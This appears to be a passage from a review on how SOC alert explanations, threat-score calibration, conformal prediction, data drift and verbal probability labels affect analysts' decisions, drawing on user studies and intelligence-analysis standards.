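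An analyst who opens an alert has to check the verdict, find the cause, choose a response and justify that choice later. Each task calls for different information:

| Task | What helps | For the login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Check the verdict | Evidence the analyst can look up | The sign-in record, with the device's identifier |
| Find the cause | Facts about this user and machine, including the likeliest harmless cause | A travel booking, or the IT department's record of a new laptop |
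| Choose a response | What an intruder could reach, and how to stop them | The account can approve payments, so end the session and phone the employee |
| Justify the choice | A record that somebody else can follow | The evidence, the time and the action taken |

The harmless cause belongs in the table because, if only 9% of alerts are real, an explanation that lists only grounds for suspicion usually omits the right answer. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about LLMs. One manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. The transfers were large, encrypted and in the middle of the night, but the model had no information about the backup schedule.

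Advice on how to respond to a threat is useful but risky. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but thought that such instructions, if wrong, would be more dangerous than a general explanation. Another pointed out that the SOC already had playbooks (approved steps for each kind of incident), which a dashboard's advice might contradict.

An explanation has to meet these needs in the time an analyst has. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift without a break. If an explanation adds a minute of reading to each alert and saves no time elsewhere, that number falls to 80.

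### What analysts ask for

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 (nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3). The survey included mock dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. In the interviews, analysts asked for a short summary, recognisable signs of an attack (such as a known malicious domain) and a next step. They rarely mentioned using attribution charts or uncertainty figures during live work. One said that a 92% confidence score would mean more with some context, such as which logs or past incidents supported it.

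Analysts' needs varied with their job and experience. Tier-1 analysts wanted the summary and the next step. Tier-2 analysts wanted a timeline connecting several alerts, because a phishing email and a later change of access rights may belong to the same attack. Tier-3 threat hunters also revise the detection rules, so they wanted to see how the model worked and how uncertain it was. Several people with at least three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step guidance, though they thought it would help newcomers.

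An earlier Norwegian study had slightly different results. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed ten staff of one SOC two alerts about attackers probing a network. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when an address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and the researchers showed it without an explanation, with one from LIME and with one from SHAP. Participants found the rule easy to understand, which is unsurprising since most of them worked with such rules. They saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. One said that SHAP and LIME pointed to values they would never have thought of checking.

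Many of the ten participants also wanted to understand the model, beyond what SHAP and LIME offered. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details. Wanting to understand the model may not conflict with tier-1 analysts' wish for brief explanations, since an analyst can learn how a detector works once, at a quiet time, and then need only a few lines per alert. The participants also wanted to see each detector's track record.

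Records of what analysts do are better evidence than these studies, which asked people what they wanted. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC sent to an LLM over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help making sense of data and gathering context, and seldom asked it to make high-stakes decisions. About 31% of the queries involved understanding a command.

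### Would a less accurate system do?

Rastogi and colleagues also found that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information would still save time almost 60% of the time if it was 60% accurate, and that people would learn from experience when to distrust it.

This finding shows what analysts prefer, but not that they perform well with a less accurate system. An explanation can seem relevant even when the verdict is wrong. The analyst's calculation also leaves out the harm done by the other 40%. If a correct explanation saves four minutes and an incorrect one wastes six, the average saving is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 minutes, and that doesn't include the attacks analysts miss because of a wrong explanation.

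Eriksson and Grov suggest that a model with more false alerts could be preferable if its alerts are easier to analyse. For example, 140 alerts at four minutes each take 560 minutes, while 100 alerts at six minutes each take 600. This argument applies only to false alarms, because an attack that the model misses produces no alert to explain.

Rastogi and colleagues turned the analysts' wishes into a proposed design called CORTEX, which would adjust each explanation to the reader's tier, the urgency of the alert and the panels that the analyst usually opens. Their example is a phishing email to the finance department:

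- **Tier 1** sees a threat score of 91 out of 100, a note that the sender's domain is known to be malicious, and an instruction to isolate the computer.
- **Tier 2** also sees that the email arrived at 08:32, that the recipient opened it at 08:34, and that code in the attachment ran at 08:35.
- **Tier 3** also sees attributions, details of the model and codes for the attack techniques.

Rastogi and colleagues report that CORTEX cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a pilot, but they don't state how many analysts took part. CORTEX also shows the least evidence to tier-1 analysts, even though Rastogi and colleagues fear that this group will blindly trust an authoritative explanation.

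### Correct verdicts without the cause

In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts often reached the right verdict without knowing why it was right. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes for six cases, all several weeks old, and could use their usual tools but no AI. They judged whether each alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. Three reviewers then assessed whether each explanation showed an understanding of the cause.

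| What the alarm reported | Actual cause | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan from inside the network | Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| Suspicious outgoing connections | Developers' traffic, which a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real threat, blocked | 9 | 5 |
| Unusual web traffic (31,518 events in a day) | Windows testing its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
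| Malicious-looking internal traffic | Unstable Wi-Fi | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real threat, quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23, but Moosmann and colleagues report 22, or 39% of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct verdict. The table also counts the Windows case as a false alarm, while in a footnote they call it a true one because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, 75% of the verdicts were correct instead of 83%. Either figure is less impressive given that four of the six alarms were false by the table's count, so someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67%.

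The security scan was the easiest to explain because a single entry in the SOC's asset database identified the scanner. The developers' traffic was the hardest. The business reason for it was not explicit in the logs, and some analysts confirmed that they had just felt the traffic was normal. In the Wi-Fi case, the clues were spread across several log fields, and in the Windows case they were among thousands of similar events.

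The marking was strict. One analyst explained the developers' traffic as "download Ubuntu" (a free operating system), which was not exactly wrong, but this SOC would normally investigate such a download. The only accepted answer was "developer test", and one reviewer initially found even that too vague. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known more than they managed to write down in five minutes, but a colleague who takes over the case has only the written note.

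Neither expertise nor confidence was a good guide to who would explain well. The three best performers had backgrounds in IT support, networks and software development. All three compared several log fields, checked them against the asset database and looked for related events. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several correct explanations. A third, who was highly confident, finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields. The study had only twelve participants, so these are individual examples, not a measured correlation. None had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study can't show whether long experience in that job helps.

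Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they had trouble finding it in time. A dashboard could therefore help by displaying the relevant asset record beside the alert, even if it showed nothing about the model. Some newer systems also do the searching. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), for example, tests LLM agents that search a live log system for evidence before giving a verdict.

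### Making a verdict cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, if a computer reports that a maze has a way through, the user has to trust it or solve the maze, unless the computer also draws the path, which the user can check in seconds. Most attributions instead describe how the model reached its answer and leave the user to find out whether the answer is right.

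Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and those were the only five in which they credited explanations with helping people and AI together outperform either alone. But they sorted the experiments themselves after the results were published, so this is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

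The benefit can be put in terms of time. Let T be the time a full investigation takes, v the time needed to read and check the explanation, and q the share of alerts that this check settles. The expected time with an explanation is

v + (1 − q) × T

which is shorter than T when v < q × T. Moosmann and colleagues cite a small study in which the median investigation took ten minutes. Suppose checking a piece of evidence takes two minutes and settles 60% of alerts. The average falls to 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes. If an attribution chart takes one minute to read but settles only 5%, the average rises to 10.5. The formula assumes that the check never settles an alert wrongly.

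In the CORTEX example, the phishing email's score of 91 gives the analyst nothing to check. The attributions are 92% for the sender's domain and 86% for the attachment, which cannot be shares of one score because they add up to 178%. Even correct shares would only show what influenced the model.

Other details are much easier to verify. The model matched the attachment's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If the dashboard displays the hash, the analyst can look it up in a malware database within a minute, and if it matches, the file is almost certainly malicious. The log entry for 08:35 shows that the code ran, so deleting the email is not enough and somebody should isolate the computer. The analyst can include both facts directly in the report to the customer.

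Suppose the email was part of a phishing exercise the company was running on its own staff. It would still come from outside and resemble earlier phishing emails, and an employee might well open it. The verdict could therefore be wrong even if every reason for suspicion was accurate. The analyst could find this out most quickly by checking the exercise schedule, but will probably do so only if the dashboard prompts them to.

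Checks of this kind can often confirm an answer but not rule it out. In the maze, a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove there is no other way out. A hash that matches no known malware doesn't prove the attachment is safe either, because attackers can get a new hash by changing the file slightly. To close the alert, the analyst needs evidence of a harmless cause, such as an entry in the exercise schedule.

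Easy checks also help only if people do them. Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted an LLM to give its reasoning and sources so they could verify its assessment. Others warned that the sources can be unreliable and that the reasoning can sound right when the answer is wrong. A few admitted they didn't always check.

If an explanation's purpose is to help an analyst verify an alert, it can be useful without being faithful. An LLM might flag the email because of the sender's name but cite the attachment's hash, and the analyst could still confirm the attack from the hash. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. Over hundreds of alerts, an analyst also learns which kinds of mistake the detector makes, and unfaithful explanations would mislead the analyst about those mistakes.

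Defenders cannot verify some scores when they have to make a decision. An EPSS score estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days, so logs cannot yet show whether the prediction will come true. A defender can check the facts used in the estimate, but then has to act on the probability.

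## How is the uncertainty of a score estimated, and when is the estimate wrong?

Acting on a probability makes sense only if it is roughly right. Suppose the company in the login example replaces its points with a model that gives probabilities, and the model gives an alert a threat score of 0.8. If that score is exactly right, one in five such alerts is still harmless. More data about past logins would not remove this uncertainty about the outcome, but a phone call to the employee might.

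The 0.8 may also be a poor estimate because the past data include few similar logins. A method called Venn-Abers shows this uncertainty as a range of probabilities. It adds the new login to the past data twice, once labelled as harmless and once as a threat, and calculates a probability each time. In the simplest case, if 3 of 4 similar past logins were attacks, the results are 3/5 and 4/5, a range from 60% to 80%. If 300 of 400 were attacks, both results round to 75%. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) applies the method to heart-monitor data.

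But a narrow range is misleading if the model no longer applies, as when all 400 logins date from before the company let its staff work abroad. Collecting more old logins won't help. In Bench's tests, Venn-Abers improved the probabilities on ordinary recordings, but the probabilities became less reliable when noise was added to the signal.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases it scores at 0.8, 80% turn out to be real threats, and likewise for every other score. Suppose 1,000 alerts score 0.8 and investigators find that 620 are real. The score overstates the probability of a real threat by 18 percentage points, a gap too large to be explained by chance with that many alerts. If there were only 10 alerts and 6 were real, chance could explain the gap, because even if the score were correct, 6 or fewer would be real about 12% of the time.

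Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. It sorts the cases into bins by score and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × | share of real threats in bin b − average score in bin b |

Some researchers instead compare the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right. With either method, the average can hide large errors. If the same detector also gives 9,000 alerts a score of 0.05, and 5% of those are real, its ECE is 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.018. This ECE looks excellent even though every high score is off by 18 points.

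A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell threats from harmless cases. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) reports a similar result for Kitsune, a well-known intrusion detector. After recalibration, Kitsune's ECE was only 0.037, but its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, was just 0.61. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

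The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless case:

Brier = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The 1,000 alerts scored 0.8, of which 62% were real threats, have a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.2² + 0.38 × 0.8² = 0.268. If the model had scored them all 0.62, the result would be 0.236. If it had given 1 to the real threats and 0 to the others, the result would be 0.

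### Correcting the scores

Recalibration uses past outcomes to convert scores into observed frequencies, so a score of 0.8 might become 0.62. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, temperature scaling adjusts only one number, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. None of these methods moves a lower-scored alert above a higher-scored one, so they can't fix a detector that ranks alerts badly.

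An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately and then compare. If five models score a login between 0.48 and 0.52, with an average of 0.5, the available evidence probably can't settle whether the login is a threat. If their scores average 0.5 but range from 0.1 to 0.9, the spread suggests that the models had too little relevant training data.

*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes ensembles as better calibrated but warns that running them on raw program files takes a lot of computation. Five models can also agree on a wrong score if they were trained on the same outdated data.

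Some uncertainty labels only restate the probability instead of measuring how uncertain it is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes marking an alert as highly uncertain when its recalibrated probability lies between 45% and 55%. This label also fits badly with the paper's escalation rule, which treats a missed attack as ten times as harmful as a false alarm and so escalates everything above 1/11, or about 9%. An alert at 10% is just above that threshold, yet it counts as "low uncertainty". Another safety rule escalates highly uncertain alerts that fall below the threshold, but no such alert can exist because the highly uncertain range starts at 45%.

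### When the base rate changes

A calibrated score can become wrong without any change in the model. Suppose a vendor calibrates a detector on data in which 20% of cases are threats, and a customer uses it where only 1% are. The meaning of a 0.8 changes as follows:

1. In the vendor's data, the odds of a threat before seeing the score were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.
2. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 16. This factor is the likelihood ratio.
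3. At the customer's site, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 99.
4. The probability is 16 ÷ (16 + 99), or about 14%.

For the border officer whose threshold for refusing entry was 29%, this is the difference between refusing a passenger and only checking the passport again.

Test data for intrusion detectors often contain far more attacks than real networks do. On one day of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used recording of network traffic with staged attacks, 41% of the records belonged to attacks. A score of 0.8 calibrated at that rate would correspond to about a 0.6% chance of an attack on a network where one record in 1,000 is an attack.

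The correction assumes that threats and harmless cases each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. Santillana used automatic methods to estimate the new proportion of attacks in traffic that contained a kind of attack absent from the training data. The estimates were 4% or less, but the true proportion was 55.5%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single probability. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, describes the common version:

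1. Set aside n past cases with known labels that the model has not trained on.
2. For each case, calculate how poorly the true label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the values from step 2 and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 999 cases and α = 5%, this is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new case, include every label whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

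If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A login scored 0.8 gets the set {threat}, one scored 0.1 gets {harmless}, and one scored 0.5 gets both labels, so the analyst can see that the score rules out neither. With a cut-off below 0.5, a set can be empty, and Li passes such cases to a person.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor one produces larger sets.

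The guarantee is an average over all cases, which is dangerous when threats are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases are threats and every case is given the set {harmless}, the sets contain the true label 99% of the time. That exceeds a 95% target, but the sets miss every threat.

Class-conditional coverage fixes this problem by requiring 95% coverage among threats and 95% among harmless cases. The software calculates a separate cut-off for each label from past cases with that label. The guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the cases within each group look the same as before. But with fewer than 19 known threats, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the software has to include "threat" in every set.

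Even then, most cases marked {threat} can be harmless when real threats are rare. Of the 9,900 harmless cases, 495 (5%) may get a set that wrongly leaves out "harmless". If all 495 are marked {threat}, along with 95 real threats, only 16% of the cases marked {threat} are real threats.

### Why security data are difficult

Attackers try to make new cases unlike the old ones. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep changing the code until no scanner detects it. When Li simulated an attacker who could query a detector's score while adjusting network traffic, the coverage of the conformal sets fell by up to 19 points.

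Li also tested a defence that used only features the attacker could not alter, directly or indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts changed the detector's inputs. Accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 points, and the protection depends on correctly identifying what an attacker can alter.

Correct labels are also scarce. Herzog and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which observed 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. In their own experiments, analysts can label 50 to 400 apps a month. Herzog and colleagues also note that labels from antivirus software can change later.

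Worse, investigators find threats mostly among high-scoring cases, because those are the ones they examine. Suppose analysts close 10,000 alerts scored 0.01 without opening them, and 300 are real attacks. The records show no attacks in this group, so the score looks too high, although the true rate is 0.03, three times the score. The same can happen at a border where officers search only high-scoring passengers. Investigators can detect the error by checking a random sample of low-scoring cases. In a sample of 300 of these alerts, analysts could expect to find about nine attacks, rather than the three implied by the score.

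When attacks are rare, there are few cases to calibrate on. A class-conditional cut-off needs at least 19 threats. At the supercomputing centre where about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack, collecting that many would take about 190,000 labelled alerts.

### Calibration after the data change

Drift is a change in the data over time. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android malware detector whose F1 score, which reflects both missed threats and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Calibration can fail even faster than the F1 score.

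Santillana tested several models on the CIC-IDS2017 traffic. The best models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.001 when the training and test data came from the same days, but the ECE was between 0.39 and 0.45 when the models were trained on the earlier days and tested on Friday's traffic. A very low ECE in a research paper therefore means little unless the test data are newer than the training data.

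Friday's traffic included a flood attack, followed by port scans. The flood resembled attacks from earlier in the week. Santillana's model still ranked this traffic almost perfectly, and recalibration on older data cut its Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056. The port scans were a kind of attack absent from the training data. On them, the AUROC fell to 0.56 and the Brier score rose to 0.539. Recalibrating with labels from the flood lowered the Brier score only to 0.504, whereas using the true share of attacks as the predicted probability for every record would have scored 0.247. Retraining on the flood raised the AUROC to 0.84 but left the calibration error unchanged.

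*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure. A detector trained on data from Monday to Thursday scored most of Friday's attacks below its alert threshold, although it still ranked them partly correctly.

Recalibration can even make matters worse. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, hid one of four types of Android malware from a detector during training and calibration, then tested it on that type. The table gives average Brier scores, with a simple baseline added for comparison:

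| Scores | Known types | Hidden type |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 0.267 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.153 | 0.296 |
| Baseline: always the true share of malware | 0.188 | 0.250 |

Platt scaling helped with familiar malware but hurt with the hidden type, for which even the unscaled scores were worse than the baseline. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four types.

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Herzog and colleagues followed ten Android malware detectors for 30 months, adding 400 newly labelled apps to the training data each month. On their main dataset, every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month. They also tested whether low confidence helped identify mistakes. The 400 least confident predictions in a month contained at most 31% of that month's errors on average, compared with 12% for 400 predictions chosen at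 random. With one method, the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong 17% of the time, about twice the typical error rate.

When conformal prediction was added to two of the detectors, setting aside the uncertain apps raised F1 on the rest by 6 to 7 points, but the confidence ranking decayed faster than it did without conformal prediction. The steady loss of accuracy did not appear on all the older datasets, so how fast accuracy falls depends heavily on the data.

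Uncertainty estimates can remain accurate on later programs but fail on difficult malware. Santillana applied conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target to Windows programs from twelve later weeks. Overall coverage stayed between 89.5% and 93.5%, and coverage of malware never fell below 88.4%. On a separate set of deliberately difficult malware, coverage was 27%.

### Noticing that a model no longer applies

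Labels arrive late, so defenders need warning signs that don't depend on them. Conformal methods provide one by measuring what share of past cases fit their predicted label as badly as the new case does. If this share is very low for many new cases, the data have probably changed. *FIRCE* (2026) uses this signal to decide when an intrusion detector needs updating. Alharbi and Syed propose combining it with a weekly comparison of new and old scores, to warn investigators about individual files and about the whole week.

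Another test trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If it succeeds, the data have changed, but if it fails, they may still have changed in a way the model missed. A detected change also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Santillana found measurable drift in the same twelve weeks in which coverage held up, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the malware type that looked least like the calibration data was not the one whose calibration worsened most. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some recent cases and check the scores against them.

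A model can also learn to label programs "unknown". Santillana trained one on programs that included many from no known family. When the Wacatac malware family changed, the model labelled only 13% of the new samples as Wacatac, but it labelled 85% as unknown instead of assigning them to the wrong family. Removing the unknown option raised the model's average score for naming families by 11 points, so the option makes the model look worse on an ordinary benchmark.

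### Confidence from language models

A dashboard can get a confidence figure from an LLM by asking it to write one, by calculating how likely it is to produce each label, or by running the same case several times and counting how often the answers agree. None of these figures is automatically calibrated. Li notes that a confidence of 0.87 in a particular attack type doesn't necessarily mean the model is right in 87% of similar cases. When software calculates the figure from label likelihoods, renaming an attack category could change its score, because longer labels tend to get lower likelihoods.

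Agreement between runs can be equally misleading, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Santillana sent about 2,000 network records to two commercial decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1, which return probabilities for the options in a question. Neither had been trained on this dataset. Their AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than chance. Yet in repeated runs on a smaller sample, Jev changed its chosen category only 1.1% of the time. When Santillana added an "unknown" option, Jev chose it for 0.35% of the records.

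General-purpose LLMs also often guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses instead of declining to answer, among those it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

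The firm revised the questions in October, so later rates are not strictly comparable with these. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the revised version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm's overall index gives accuracy on these questions twice the weight of not guessing, so the model with the top score doesn't necessarily have the lowest hallucination rate.

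The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. A model with a lower rate can therefore still be wrong more often when it answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers 5 wrongly and leaves 5 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 50% (5 of 10), and about 5% of its answers are wrong (5 of 95). Another model answers 50 correctly, answers 5 wrongly and leaves 45 unanswered. Its rate is only 10% (5 of 50), but about 9% of its answers are wrong (5 of 55).

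These questions test factual knowledge, so the results don't show how often an LLM will misjudge an alert or whether its "92% confident" is accurate. A SOC can measure both by recording the LLM's stated confidence for each alert and comparing it with the outcome, including a random sample of alerts the LLM would have closed. It has to repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changes the model.

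## How do people read probabilities, ranges and confidence labels?

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead a reader who misinterprets it. Intelligence analysts have argued about this problem since the 1950s, because they describe uncertain threats to officials who must act on those descriptions.

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the CIA office that produced it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

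With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They first attached odds to 11 expressions, decided that such fine distinctions were unjustified, and ended up with five:

- **Almost certain:** 93%, give or take about 6 points
- **Probable:** 75%, give or take about 12
- **Chances about even:** 50%, give or take about 10
- **Probably not:** 30%, give or take about 10
- **Almost certainly not:** 7%, give or take about 5

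They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent conceded the second point and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

Wark's survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports both sides. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose odds within 10 points of the most common answer. Among analysts, 90% did so for "probably", 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility". Policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts, as the official did in Kent's story.

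### Official scales and how people read them

US intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary, known as ICD 203. It is part of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. Both have seven bands, but they don't always agree with each other or with Kent:

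| Probability | Kent | US standard | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Between two bands | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 42% | Chances about even | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 50% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | Between two bands |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Highly likely |

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This reason is weaker for a threat score, which a model calculates as a number. Still, a score of 14.3% is falsely precise if the past data support anything from 5% to 30%.

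A standard vocabulary helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked them for the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the writers had in mind. One group saw only the probability phrase, such as "very unlikely". A second also saw the official range in brackets, a third could display the range by hovering over the phrase, and a fourth could open a table of definitions.

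Agreement with the official ranges averaged 32% when people saw the phrase alone and 66% when the range was added in brackets. The other two formats brought no substantial improvement. In a pilot test, only 4 of 12 people noticed the mouse-over text, and in an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, people clicked the link to the definitions only one time in eight. A dashboard that puts its definition of "high risk" behind a small information icon will probably do no better.

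The 66% partly reflects how Wintle and colleagues measured agreement. They divided the overlap between the reader's range and the intended range by the total span of both. Someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" as 10–15% has understood it well, but scores only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

Verbal probability phrases may be unnecessary when readers are given numerical ranges. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment that followed a NATO standard. Readers' interpretations matched the standard better when the assessment gave numerical ranges, with or without words, than when it used words alone.

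When probabilities are expressed in words, readers also tend to underestimate high ones and overestimate low ones, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA). Most threat probabilities are low, so verbal labels would tend to make them sound higher than they are. The choice of phrase can also hint at what to do. "There is a small chance of an attack" suggests taking precautions, while "an attack is unlikely" suggests not bothering, although both could describe a probability of 14%.

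Some critics want fewer probability bands. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst, proposes four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The analyst recalls that very few of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the official scale. But wide bands are a problem when threats are rare. The proposal seems to treat everything below 30% as unlikely, so a 1% threat and a 25% threat would get the same label. If a missed threat is 50 times as harmful as a needless check, only the 25% threat is worth checking.

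Leaving out how much a probability changes can matter even when the direction is clear. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) discuss a US military report that recommended sending more troops to Afghanistan. They argue that the important question was whether the troops would raise the chance of success enough to justify sending them, not just whether they would raise it. A dashboard arrow labelled "risk increased" also leaves out the size of the change, so it looks the same whether risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 40%.

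### Likelihood and confidence are different things

A probability describes how likely an event is. In intelligence analysis, confidence describes how good the evidence for that probability is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how carefully they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

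The difference matters most when someone could gather more evidence. Take a passenger at a border with a 14% probability of being a real threat. A needless check costs 1 unit and a missed threat costs 50, as before. Now compare two ways of arriving at 14%:

- **Good evidence:** thousands of similar cases show that the probability is 14%.
- **Poor evidence:** the probability is either 1% or 27%, and each is equally plausible.

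If the officer has to decide at once, the best decision is the same for both passengers. Letting either through unchecked has an expected loss of 0.14 × 50 = 7, and checking has an expected loss of 0.86 × 1 = 0.86, assuming that a check always finds a real threat. But suppose a database lookup could settle whether the second passenger's probability is 1% or 27%. At 1%, the officer would skip the check, with an expected loss of 0.5. At 27%, the officer would check, with an expected loss of 0.73. The average is about 0.62 instead of 0.86, so the lookup is worth up to about a quarter of a needless check for the second passenger and nothing for the first.

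A dashboard that merges likelihood and confidence into one amber label hides the difference between them. Amber could mean a well-supported estimate of 14%, which calls for a check, or a guess of 60% based on three old cases, which calls for more evidence before anybody refuses entry. A paper from the US National Intelligence University quotes an analyst who blamed the confusion on trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

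Senior officials found it confusing when a report gave a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so ODNI forbids analysts from doing that. According to the National Intelligence University, the confusion continued after the rule took effect. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports, which makes the label nearly useless.

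Probability and confidence are also connected. The paper calls it nonsensical to judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is poor, the probability shouldn't be so extreme. The same applies to an alert with a threat score of 98% and a "low confidence" label.

Experiments suggest that readers mix up probability and confidence even when the labels are separate. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence labels had more effect on where readers placed the range around an estimate than on how wide they made it, although width is what the labels should mainly affect. An officer who sees "14%, low confidence" may therefore read it as less than 14% and let the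 passenger through, even though low confidence is a reason to look more closely.

Most of the analysts and most of the other participants in Irwin and Mandel's study considered numbers more informative than words. The analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred, while most of the others preferred numbers. Participants also gave a best estimate and limits, at different times, for the numbers they associated with "likely" and "unlikely". About a quarter of the analysts and over half of the others gave answers that were inconsistent with one another.

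On many dashboards, "confidence" instead means the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. If a passenger is marked "harmless, 86% confidence", the model assigns a 14% probability to that passenger being a threat. The 86% doesn't show how good the evidence is.

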